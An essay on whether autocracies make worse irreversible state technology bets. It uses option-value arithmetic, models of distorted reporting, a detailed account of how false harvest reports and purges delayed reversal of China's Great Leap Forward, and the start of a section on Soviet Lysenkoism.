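# Do autocracies make worse irreversible technology bets under rapid change?

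## What counts as an irreversible technology bet, and why regime type might matter

A technology bet is a large state commitment to one technology or technical programme, made before anyone knows whether it will work. Governments place such bets when they pick a reactor design for a whole country, reorganise farming around a new method, or put public money into a chip industry that does not yet exist. Some of these commitments are easy to drop, but irreversible ones use up lives, skills, capital or years that no later government can get back. Political scientists and economists have long disagreed about whether autocracies handle irreversible bets worse than democracies, especially when conditions change quickly.

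Famous examples are a poor guide because they can be found for either side. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of crash industrialisation and collective farming that began in 1958, ended in one of the worst famines in history. Stalin's government imposed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's mistaken theory of heredity on Soviet biology. But South Korea's military rulers pushed a poor country into steel and shipbuilding, and those industries lasted. Among democracies, Britain and France built Concorde, a supersonic airliner that only their own state airlines bought, while the United States put people on the Moon within a decade of deciding to. The examples people remember are also a biased sample, though it is not obvious in which direction. Autocratic catastrophes are large enough to be remembered, which makes autocracies look worse. But censorship can hide programmes that were merely wasteful,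 which makes autocracies look better, since similar failures in a democracy lead to parliamentary inquiries and books.

### Regimes and degrees of irreversibility

A democracy is a regime whose rulers can lose office in competitive elections and whose citizens can criticise them openly. An autocracy is a regime whose rulers cannot lose office in competitive elections. Holding elections does not make a country a democracy. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of the economics of dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that dictators use elections to gather information, discipline officials or project strength, but not to let the population replace them.

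Autocracies range from institutionalised ones, where a party, legislature, military body or set of rules constrains the leader, to personalist ones, where one person or a very small group decides with few constraints. Egorov and Sonin cite Mexico's ruling party between 1930 and 1994, and the Chinese Communist Party between 1976 and 2019, as parties that regularly rotated their top leaders. A country can also move along this range. The Chinese government, for example, has since removed limits on the paramount leader's power. The distinction matters because most of the arguments against autocracy apply more strongly to personalist rule, and some cross-country studies find a growth penalty there in particular.

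A technology bet is irreversible to the degree that it is hard or impossible to undo. A government can resell the land it bought for a factory, and the machines at a loss, but it cannot quickly replace a generation of scientists it dismissed or bring back people who died as a result of the bet. Some technologies are harder to abandon because of what countries build around them. Holding back can also be irreversible, because a country that lets a rival establish an industry first may never get another chance to enter it.

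### The value of waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known option value, or the value of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974, writing about development that destroys a natural environment, and Claude Henry reached it independently the same year. They showed that even a decision-maker who does not mind risk should hold back somewhat from an irreversible act when better information is on its way, because committing gives up the chance to use that information.

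Suppose a programme is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80, and nobody can yet tell which. Committing now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, so a government with no other option should go ahead. If the government could first run a trial that costs 10 and reveals the programme's value, it would commit in the good case, gaining 100, and cancel in the bad case, gaining nothing. Waiting for the trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, four times as much as committing now.

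Irreversibility creates the gap. If the government could commit at once and back out of the bad case for a loss of 20 instead of 80, immediate commitment would also be worth 40, and the trial would add no value.

The trial helps only if its result reaches the person who decides. Suppose officials always report "good" when the truth is good, but also report "good" with probability q when the truth is bad. A ruler who acts on the reports loses 80 whenever they are falsely good, so waiting is worth 40 − 40q. At q = 0.25 that is 30. At q = 0.75 it is 10, the same as committing blind, so the trial adds nothing. Above 0.75, a ruler who trusts the reports does worse than one who commits without a trial.

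The general name for this is information distortion, which means systematic error in subordinates' reports caused by their incentives. A shrewd ruler will suspect it. If he knows that q is 0.75, he can work out that a "good" report is true only about 57 per cent of the time. He can then avoid running a worthless trial, but he still cannot tell which reports are false. Distortion can also make a ruler too cautious. If the bad outcome is −120, blind commitment loses 10 on average. A ruler who knows that q exceeds two-thirds then has no use for the trial and drops the programme, even though it would have returned 100 in half of cases.

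Rapid change raises the cost of delay. If waiting for the trial costs c instead of 10, the trial beats immediate commitment only while c + 40q is below 40. A country with honest officials (q = 0) should therefore wait until delay costs 40, while one with q at 0.5 should stop waiting once delay costs 20. So a ruler who rushes may be acting sensibly given the bad information he has, and the fault lies in whatever makes q high.

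### Why bad news may not reach the ruler

The best-known account of a high q starts from fear. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that dictators can command displays of devotion but cannot find out whether the devotion is real. His example is the emperor Nero, who received every prize the Greek cities had for lyre playing and concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. The more subjects fear a ruler, the less they will say that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and, in Wintrobe's view, has more reason to feel insecure.

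*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who walked onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting the usual cheers and was jeered. Within four days he and his wife were dead. The paper's formal model has the same structure as the trial above. A popular ruler always sees signs of support, and an unpopular one sees them with probability q, which rises with the regime's repressiveness. But repression also makes it easier to crush opponents. Whether the ruler faces a dilemma depends on how repressive the regime is. With little repression, public support is mostly genuine and there is no dilemma. With a great deal, the ruler stops believing the applause and sends out the security forces anyway. In between, if he was unlikely to be popular to begin with, he gambles that the applause is real and sometimes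 loses power.

That result concerns a ruler's safety, and applying it to technology takes a further step. Gilli and Li (2021), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, describe Wintrobe's approach as covering economic news too: the people whose backing keeps the dictator in office exaggerate how well the economy is doing, he expects this, and he ends up without information he can trust. But a failed reactor test does not in itself signal opposition to the ruler, and a ruler who fears public opinion can still let engineers speak frankly to him in private. The dilemma is probably most severe for technology when the ruler has publicly backed the programme, because a report of low yields then reflects on him.

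Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that even employees who don't fear their boss have reason to agree with him when he judges their work subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson explains why in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can work to get a good estimate, and the boss has a rougher one of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by checking how close the employee's answer is to his. The employee then has reason to spend his effort guessing the boss's opinion. A rational boss expects this and discounts the agreement, but he still loses the independent estimate. Prendergast also found that the problem tends to push firms towards more centralised decisions. In a state, that would put even more weight on the judgement of a leader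 whom nobody contradicts.

Two replies weaken the model. Hanson objects that such a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men announce theirs. He suggests that bosses have bosses of their own, and each wants to look as though his subordinates agree with him. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the model's conclusion by showing that under well-designed contracts the worker will both exert effort and tell the truth. This is a stronger answer for a firm than for a dictatorship, because the subordinate has to believe that the superior will honour the contract when the news is bad. Egorov and Sonin argue that unconstrained rulers have more trouble than democratic leaders in making credible promises of any kind.

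Yes-men exist in democracies too, and Prendergast was writing about firms. Democracies may differ in having more independent voices that can contradict the official report. Suppose two reporters each independently hide bad news half the time, and the government commits only if both say "good". A bad programme is then approved a quarter of the time, and the value of waiting rises from 20 to 30. An opposition party, a newspaper or a court can be the second reporter. If both reporters fear the same leader, they will probably lie on the same occasions, and the gain shrinks towards zero. A review of Wintrobe's book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, calls free speech and the ballot box "hardly perfect solutions", but dictatorships are worse off without them.

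Autocrats know this and look for substitutes, but each has drawbacks. Egorov and Sonin explain that free media would inform the ruler but also his opponents. Secret services keep the news private, but the ruler must then share power with them. Some regimes accept some of these drawbacks. Egorov and Sonin cite research which found that Chinese censors tended to leave criticism alone and block posts that could help people organise. They also cite work on Chinese village elections as a source of information for Beijing. Setting q at 1 for every autocracy would therefore be wrong.

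Distortion may also grow with time. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze 2024) mathematically models a ruler who sets a target and corrects any shortfall he sees, while advisers hide part of it. If output falls 10 short and they conceal 8, he orders remedies for 2. The model assumes that concealment never shrinks, because an adviser who starts telling the truth makes things look suddenly worse and has to explain why. Control works well for a few months to a year and then decays over many years, while the ruler still thinks the government is doing reasonably well. Putkaradze fits the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. One series from one country is weak evidence, and the decay follows largely from the assumption that concealment cannot shrink. When he lets advisers correct small lies under cover of ordinary fluctuations, the system becomes more stable. The assumption is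 plausible for large lies, though, and it gives a reason why failure can stay hidden long after advisers could easily have reported it.

### Loyal advisers and leaders who stay too long

A ruler can make his own information worse through the people he appoints. Egorov and Sonin argue that a competent minister is better at telling real threats from false ones, but also better at seeing when the ruler is weak and he would gain by changing sides. An insecure ruler therefore prefers loyal but mediocre ministers. He can rationally end up poorly informed even when able candidates are available.

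The evidence they gather is mostly from China, and it is mixed. Research on the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against much of his own party, found that the purges replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. For the years after Mao, one study found that the party overcame this problem through job rotation and promotion, while another found that nepotism played a major part in promotion at the very top. Party institutions seem to reduce the problem but not remove it.

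*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, by Egorov and Sonin, presents a harsher version, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes the ruler safer today but means he would lose more if he fell. He therefore values loyalty more and competence less, and makes worse decisions. By the time he makes a disastrous choice, the subordinates who know better cannot stop it.

A model that Daron Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published in 2010 bears more directly on change than the arguments about fear and loyalty do. Kellogg Insight's *Which Form of Government Is Best?* (2012) describes it for general readers. The model classifies regimes by how much say the current government has over who joins the next one, from none in a perfect democracy to one person's complete control in an absolute dictatorship. Members of a government will not bring in people able enough to replace them,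 so bad governments can last. As long as conditions stay the same, the model does not generally rank imperfect democracies above or below dictatorships, because either can end up with the better people.

The ranking appears when conditions change. Suppose a country has six people, three brilliant generals and three brilliant economists. During a war, the generals govern, which works well under any regime. Then the war ends and a recession begins. In a democracy, voters can bring in the economists. In a dictatorship, the generals ought to appoint an economist, but they fear he would bring in his friends and push them out, so they keep governing through a crisis they do not understand. Egorov told Kellogg Insight that this gives an "unambiguous prediction" that the more democratic a country is, the better it replaces people who are no longer suited to governing it.

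This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect autocracies to do worse under rapid change in particular, but it has limits. The example leaves out speed and assumes that voters can recognise who understands the new problem, which is hard when the problem is technical. It also considers only who is in charge, but a lasting leader can sometimes change a policy or hand it to a capable official who poses no threat to him.

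### The case for autocratic speed

Autocracies can act fast. A ruler who needs no parliamentary majority can commit the country this year, while a democratic government may have to get past a second chamber, the courts, regional authorities and planning objections, any of which can stop it. Companies that depend on the existing technology lobby against its replacement. Elections come every few years, so one government pays for a programme that takes twenty years to produce benefits, and another gets the credit. Putkaradze observes that complaints about politicians' short horizons and their habit of telling people what they want to hear go back to Plato. Autocracy's supporters praise it for quick, long-term solutions. The trial example supports them if waiting costs more than 40, because skipping the trial is then the right choice.

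Speed is most valuable to a country that is catching up. If the technology already works abroad, the chance of success might be 90 per cent instead of 50. Committing at once would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 82, while a trial with perfectly honest reporting would be worth only 80. Waiting would be a mistake, and distorted reports would do little harm because there is little left to find out. Egorov and Sonin attribute decades of Chinese growth partly to this technological backwardness and think that concentrated power becomes an obstacle nearer the frontier, where no other country has tried the technology first.

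Autocracies can also impose losses. Any large shift hurts some people, such as farmers who lose land to a factory or consumers who pay more for protected local goods. A ruler who can ignore them can finish the programme. But their complaints are sometimes the first evidence that the programme is failing, and a ruler who silences them loses that evidence.

The claim that autocrats govern better because they have long horizons is weaker than it looks. Mancur Olson compared a secure dictator to a bandit who settles down and wants his victims to prosper so that he can take more from them. The longer he expects to stay, the better he should govern. Egorov and Sonin reply that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had the largest stakes in their countries and brought disaster on them, and that long tenures have generally gone with worse results. Gilli and Li list rulers who began well and deteriorated, including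 Robert Mugabe, under whom life expectancy in Zimbabwe reached 59 years in 1990 and fell to 37 by 2005. They argue that a bad ruler imitates a good one only while his backers are unsure which he is, because once they know, he has no reputation left to protect. Gilli and Li's cases are hand-picked, and they grant that each also had other causes. An institutionalised party may fit Olson's argument better than a single ruler does, because it expects to outlive any one leader.

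### Four ways to fail

Speed also matters when ending a bet. Error correction means noticing that a policy is failing and changing it, whether by persuasion, rules, courts or replacing the leader. A dictator who can start a programme by decree can also cancel it by decree. In a democracy, the vetoes that prevent a rush into a bad programme can also protect that programme once contractors, regions and unions depend on it. The same type of regime could therefore help at one stage and hurt at another. A single verdict of "worse" or "better" would hide this, so four kinds of failure need to be considered separately.

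A choice is bad if the information available at the time didn't justify committing. Neither a loss nor a win is enough to show whether a leader chose well. The bet in the example is worth taking if no trial is possible, even though it loses 80 half the time.

Learning late means that evidence of failure exists somewhere in the system but does not reach the person who decides. Reversing late means that he knows and carries on, perhaps because admitting failure would weaken him. Both lengthen the delay before reversal, the time between the first clear evidence of failure and the change of policy. If the loss in the bad case is 20 after one year and grows by 20 with each further year, a government that commits at once has made a bet worth 40 if it would back out after one year, but only 10 if it would take four. To tell whether a ruler was ignorant or stubborn, historians need records of what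 information reached him and when, which autocracies often keep closed.

A government reverses a bet badly when the exit itself does damage. It may throw out the working parts of a programme along with the broken ones, drop a bet that was about to succeed, or leave without preparing. An autocrat's freedom from vetoes can be a disadvantage here, because the public argument that slows a democratic reversal is also where people point out what the country will need afterwards. A leader who has never admitted that the policy might end has had no reason to order the vaccines and spare parts or train the staff that ending it requires.

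## The Great Leap Forward: false harvest reports and a delayed reversal

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in steel output within fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward was his plan to do this by using China's abundant rural labour in place of the machinery it lacked. It began that winter with a mass campaign to build dams and canals. In August 1958 the Politburo, the party's leading body, decided to reorganise the countryside into people's communes. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) cites an official estimate that nearly 99 per cent of peasants had joined one by the end of the year. The communes, which averaged 5,000 households, took over land, tools and animals. Their members ate in communal kitchens and earned no more for working harder.

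About 41 million people, or 21 per cent of the farm workforce, stopped farming between 1957 and 1958, according to earlier research cited in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). Some 17 million moved into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and 16 million into industrial jobs in the cities. In many places too few people remained to harvest the crops, which rotted. The Leap was a bet more on ways of organising production than on machines, but it fits the definition of a technology bet because the party committed the whole country to unproven methods.

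Mao had been warned before the Great Leap Forward. In 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai and other leaders complained that an earlier drive for collective farms was going too fast, and Mao had to drop it. A similar Soviet programme under Stalin had ended in famine. In 1957 Mao himself told party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain from peasants (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

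Mao's colleagues lost most of their power to restrain him between 1956 and 1958. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 punished about half a million people, many of them officials who had criticised party policy at his invitation. In early 1958 he made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, confess publicly to excessive caution. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts and enthusiasts rose. He also cut meetings of the Politburo's Standing Committee, which made the main decisions, from two a week to six a year. In about a year China moved a long way from institutionalised towards personalist autocracy.

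### A harvest that doubled on paper

On 8 June 1958 village officials in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. The real average for Chinese grain that year was about 1.6. Ten days later a claim from Hubei was more than twice as high as Henan's, and by late September officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. Guangdong claimed a rice yield of about 450 tonnes per hectare. People called these announcements "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and the party newspaper *People's Daily* ran hundreds of articles celebrating them.

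The provinces' totals were less absurd but still badly wrong. Fan and colleagues list the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported to Beijing beside the later corrected figures, and every province had over-reported. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4 per cent. Sichuan, the most populous province, reported twice its actual harvest, and Shandong reported 50 million tonnes when it had harvested 12.3 million, an exaggeration of 307.8 per cent. Together the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes but had harvested about 186 million.

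The leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were exaggerated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for this. He put the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Tan discounted the reports, as the boss in Prendergast's model does, but they were so inflated that even his minimum was 88 per cent too high. Fan and colleagues suspect that Mao's wishful thinking kept him from discounting further.

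Nothing else could have corrected the figure. The state had closed private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. The press printed only successes, and local officials staged the tours on which leaders inspected the countryside. Local statistical bureaus answered to local governments. Xue Muqiao, who directed the national bureau, advised his provincial counterparts to report whatever agricultural statistics pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine numbers in case Beijing asked for them later. Some provincial offices therefore probably held accurate figures throughout the famine. The 22 provinces reported separately, but their leaders all feared Mao and hoped to please him, so they all exaggerated their harvests.

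### Less sowing, more procurement, record exports

Beijing acted on the false harvest reports. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the apparent surplus of grain, and he proposed resting some of the land. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The harvest fell by about 15 per cent that year, partly because less land was sown and partly because the communes had weakened work incentives and industry had taken farm workers.

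Meanwhile the state took more grain, because procurement quotas, the amounts each area had to sell to the state, now depended on estimated output. Officials who had exaggerated their harvests therefore had to deliver more. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that procurement rose by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1959 while output fell by 13 per cent. When areas couldn't meet their quotas, officials accused peasants of hiding grain, searched their houses and withheld their rations.

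China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s, and another 2.72 million in 1960. Meng and colleagues estimate that heavy labour and healthy child development required an average of 1,871 calories per person per day, and that a kilogram of grain provides 3,587 calories. By those estimates, the 1959 exports alone could have fed about 22 million people for a year. State granaries also held 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960.

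Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about one million people in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. These figures are low because they compare death rates that the government published in 1983 with the average for 1955 to 1957, which leaves out any deaths the official series missed. Other estimates of the total start at 16.5 million, from the demographer Ansley Coale in 1981. Judith Banister later estimated 30 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng at least 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. Zhou mentions some Chinese historians who estimate 55 million.

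Estimates of the death toll differ partly because they count different things. Some cover three years and others four or more, and Dikötter's includes at least three million people whom officials tortured to death or deliberately killed. Local officials also reported too few deaths in some places and too many residents in others. In Taihe county, Anhui, more than 85,000 people died in 1960, but officials reported 68,000. In Xinyang prefecture, Henan, officials added more than 140,000 nonexistent people to the census, and inflating the population was a way to claim larger rations. Historians could narrow the range with more access to local archives, but in 2012 the State Archives Administration barred them from reading documents dating from 1949 onwards.

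### Lushan, Xinyang and the retreat

The leadership had begun a partial retreat from the Leap in the first half of 1959, but the retreat ended that July and August at a party meeting in Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap's radicalism and the false reporting of yields. Mao treated it as an attack and purged him. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, though according to Fan and colleagues his letter did not mention famine.

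Fan and colleagues' draft mistakenly places the Lushan meeting in November 1959. The meeting took place before the state collected most of its grain in October and November, so the leaders still had time to lower that autumn's quotas. Lower quotas might have greatly reduced deaths the following winter and spring, when the famine was at its worst. Instead, officials across the country saw what had happened to Peng, reported high yields again and hid the dead.

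At least a million people died in Xinyang between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and suppressed the news. Mao did not learn of the deaths until 24 October 1960, about six months after the worst was over. He then sent colleagues to investigate and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted the normal reporting channels. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, made a long visit to his home district in Hunan in the first half of 1961 and came back convinced that the yields had been invented and that the famine was widespread.

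Historians disagree about when the reversal started. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, when the government began sending workers back to their villages, cut urban rations and let households cook and store their own food again. But the 1960 harvest fell too, because hungry peasants had eaten the seed and unripe crops and were too weak to work. Large-scale relief came only in 1961, when grain imports rose to 5.8 million tonnes from 66,000 the year before, procurement fell sharply and peasants sowed more land. Deaths dropped by about four-fifths within a year, which suggests that earlier relief could have prevented many deaths.

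At a conference of seven thousand officials in 1962, Mao faced more criticism than he ever had before, and Liu, who led the correction of the policy, largely took over running the country. But Mao remained leader, and four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution, in part to remove Liu.

### Who knew, and when

Fan and colleagues try to infer what Mao believed in the winter of 1959 from what each level of government did with grain. Under the procurement system, Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send to other provinces and for export. From 1958, provincial governments decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that lacked food, and their officials controlled the granaries from day to day. If Beijing knew that a province was starving, it should have taken less grain from it, and if provincial officials knew, they should have sold more back to the villages.

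The study covers nearly all of China's provinces from 1954 to 1966. It measures the severity of the famine in four ways: the fall in grain output, official death rates, the number of survivors born in each year counted in the 1990 census, and deaths of children aged one to six reported by about 460,000 women in a 1988 survey. The regressions control for permanent differences between provinces, nationwide changes from year to year, rainfall, population, urbanisation and procurement. The output measure gives the clearest results, which the table restates as the response to a harvest 100 tonnes below a province's average for 1955 to 1957.

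| Year | Change in grain Beijing took out (tonnes) | Change in grain the province sold back to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

When floods struck in 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from the provinces that suffered. In 1959 and 1960 it made no detectable reduction of this kind, although the provinces were already moving grain back to the villages and running down their stocks. Fan and colleagues conclude that local officials knew of the famine by 1959 but Beijing did not until about the end of 1960.

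The evidence for what the provinces knew is fairly good but not uniform. With official death rates as the measure, the 1959 response is only marginally significant, and it disappears once the regression controls for the strength of party membership in each province.

The inference about Beijing is weaker. The 1958 reform fixed each province's transfers on the basis of 1957 levels, so Beijing may have left them unchanged because it had promised to, or preferred to, rather than because it was ignorant. The draft also reports that in 1959 Beijing took more grain from provinces where more people died, and treats this as a sign that it did not know. But taking grain from a province would itself cause deaths there. The method also assumes that Beijing would have acted if it had known, which other historians dispute.

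### Rigid quotas

Meng and colleagues explain the deaths without relying on false reports. They estimate that after procurement in 1959 the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they think people needed to survive. On average there was enough food, so the famine came from how it was distributed. More people died in the regions that grew more grain per head, the reverse of what one would expect if the poorest land had simply failed.

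Meng and colleagues trace part of the famine to grain quotas that Beijing set in advance and could not easily change. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes to live. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, but in one year out of five both harvests are 20 per cent lower. Planners who want everyone to eat equally on average will take 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year to feed the city. In a bad year A grows 200 and keeps 94, which is below subsistence, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. The two regions together still have just enough, but people starve in the more fertile one. Because audits took at least two years, Meng and colleagues estimate real quotas from harvests at least that old. They find that deaths rose where actual output fell short of what those harvests predicted, and they attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to the inflexible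 quotas.

Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas weren't rigid in other years. In 1954 the state cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain to the province. Across provinces, procurement moved with the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They argue that false information must have kept the state from adjusting quotas in those two years.

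This is a good reply, but the two explanations mostly fit together. Meng and colleagues accept that exaggerated reports would have raised the quotas further. They also suggest that Beijing might have wanted quotas that ignored local reports because, before the Leap, village leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain. On that view, rigid quotas were a response to distorted information, and they left the government unable to use honest reports.

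One of Meng and colleagues' numbers looks less secure than the rest. Using county records, He and Wu find that the average county kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year during the famine, or about 1,620 calories a day. That is still twice Meng and colleagues' survival threshold, but He and Wu put subsistence at roughly 165 kilograms. If they are right, the overall shortage explains more of the famine and unequal distribution explains less.

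### Ambition and fear

Some provinces took much more grain from their peasants than others, and Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, linked the difference to provincial leaders' career incentives. Some of these leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee and others were alternates, a junior rank with much more to gain from promotion. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people than provinces under full members, and that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

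That result is no longer safe to rely on. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable and reported that, according to its authors, the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already retested the idea by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average one. But Kung co-wrote the original article, so this is not an independent confirmation.

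He and Wu look at fear instead. They collected the number of people purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign in 1,389 counties. In counties with more victims, officials were more likely to exaggerate harvests, peasants were left with less grain and more people died. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand in a county with 226 victims, compared with 26 in a county with 55. That difference is a small part of the rise from the normal rate of 10 to 13 per thousand. However, a comparison between counties cannot measure fear that officials felt everywhere, and there was presumably a good deal of that after Lushan.

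### Did Mao know and accept the deaths?

Zhou thinks that the leadership in Beijing knew how many people were starving and carried on, believing that the deaths were necessary. In the archives she read, a telephone report of 25 April 1958 from the Central Committee's own office recorded serious food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. In Luliang county, Yunnan, and nearby counties, nearly 24,000 people died by August 1958 after officials forced villagers to dig irrigation works with little to eat. The provincial committee reported this to Beijing with an apology. Mao replied that it was a "good report" and that the province had learned its lesson. Xie Fuzhi, the provincial party secretary responsible, soon became minister of public security. In the first half of February 1959, the Shandong provincial committee received 266 letters about food crises, some passed down from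 the Central Committee.

Fan and colleagues reject the idea that Mao accepted deaths on this scale. They argue that the peasants were his power base, that he knew famines had helped bring down dynasties, and that he changed course once he understood. This argument about his motives is inconclusive. The exports and the reduced sowing are better evidence that he was misinformed. A leader who knew that the 1959 harvest was about 170 million tonnes would have had no reason to cut the sown area, even if he cared nothing for the dead, because he needed grain to feed the cities and buy foreign machinery.

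Both sets of evidence make sense if Mao knew that people were dying but believed that the grain existed. If the harvest had been a record, deaths would have looked like the fault of corrupt officials or of peasants hiding food. After Luliang, the central government ordered that everyone should eat at least 2,500 calories a day, which made sense only if there was enough food. When a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that all was well. The false harvest figure helped hide the famine and led the leaders to misinterpret what they could see of it.

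The length of the delay depends on what counts as clear evidence. Counting from Luliang, in the autumn of 1958, the first measures came nearly two years later, in 1960, and relief came after more than two years, in 1961. Counting from Peng's letter, the delay was twelve to eighteen months. Mao learned the scale late, as Fan and colleagues say, but he also refused correction when it was offered, and by purging Peng he made sure that he would learn even later.

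### Would a democracy have stopped it?

The best-known general lesson drawn from the famine is the economist Amartya Sen's claim that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He had argued earlier, in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), that famines usually happen because some people lose the means to obtain food, not because a country runs out of it. He reasoned that an elected government that let people starve would face voters and an opposition, and that a free press would alert the government to hunger before it spread. His main contrast was between China and India, which had repeated food crises after independence but nothing resembling China's famine of 1960.

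China in 1959 fits the argument closely. It had no newspaper that could print what the provincial statisticians knew, and the minister who spoke up had no parliament to protect him. But critics have found several cases that fit it less well. In Sudan perhaps a quarter of a million people died in 1988 under an elected government, which was fighting a civil war and obstructed relief to the region where they lived. Malawi suffered a famine in 2002, eight years after its first multiparty elections and soon after a state agency had sold off the country's grain reserve. Estimates of the deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands. In 2005 Niger's elected president dismissed talk of famine, saying that his opponents and aid agencies were exploiting it. In the Indian state of Bihar, the authorities declared a famine in 1967 only after an election had removed the governing party, although deaths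 seem to have been fairly few.

The claim that functioning democracies do not have famines cannot be disproved if its defenders treat the famines in Sudan, Malawi and Niger as proof that those countries were not functioning democracies. A weaker version is better supported. No country with competitive elections and broad voting rights has had a famine that killed millions, and Meng and colleagues attribute more than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's roughly 70 million famine deaths to centrally planned economies such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. Sudan's case suggests that elections protect people mainly when the government needs their votes or has to answer to others who care about them.

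Autocracy does not make famine inevitable either. The same party sent grain to flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, when Mao's colleagues could still contradict him, and China has had no famine since 1961, though it has not become a democracy. Central planning was in place by the mid-1950s, so it cannot by itself explain the famine's timing. By 1959, however, reporting a bad harvest had become much more dangerous for officials, and the central government had given up control over how much grain went back to the villages.

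Sen himself noticed a limit to what elections and a free press can do. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India, because its ordinary death rates were higher than China's, had more additional deaths every eight years than China had suffered in the whole famine. Indian newspapers and opposition parties could force a government to act on a sudden crisis in one district, but they had much less success with undernourishment that changed little from year to year.

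## Lysenkoism: a rejected theory imposed on Soviet biology

Unlike Mao, whose officials told him what he wanted to hear about the harvest, Soviet leaders heard from qualified scientists for almost twenty years that the agronomist Trofim Lysenko was wrong, and they backed him anyway. Lysenko promised quick increases in crop yields and rejected genetics. Plant scientists publicly asked for proper tests of his main technique in 1929, and biologists went on criticising him until August 1948, when the Communist Party made his theory official doctrine. Genetics did not fully return to Soviet teaching and research until after the party removed his last patron, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964.

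### Genes and chilled seed

By the 1920s geneticists had good evidence that parents pass on traits through genes, which sit on chromosomes. Genes sometimes mutate, but cold weather does not make a plant's genes mutate towards hardiness. To get a hardier wheat, a breeder has to cross varieties and select the best offspring over several generations. Soviet breeders took ten to twelve years to produce a new variety. They were among the world's best, and Nikolai Vavilov, the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, had collected seeds in about fifty countries for them to work with.

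Lysenko began with vernalisation. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it normally needs a period of cold before it will flower. Vernalisation means moistening and chilling the seed so that it can be sown in spring and still harvested that summer. The effect is real, but Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, point out that American, Russian and German researchers had studied it before Lysenko without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko said it would raise them greatly. He also came to believe that the treatment altered heredity, so that winter wheat could permanently become spring wheat. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, he built this into a general theory that living conditions reshape heredity and that grafting can mix the heredity of two plants as crossing does.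 He called it Michurinist biology, after a popular fruit breeder.

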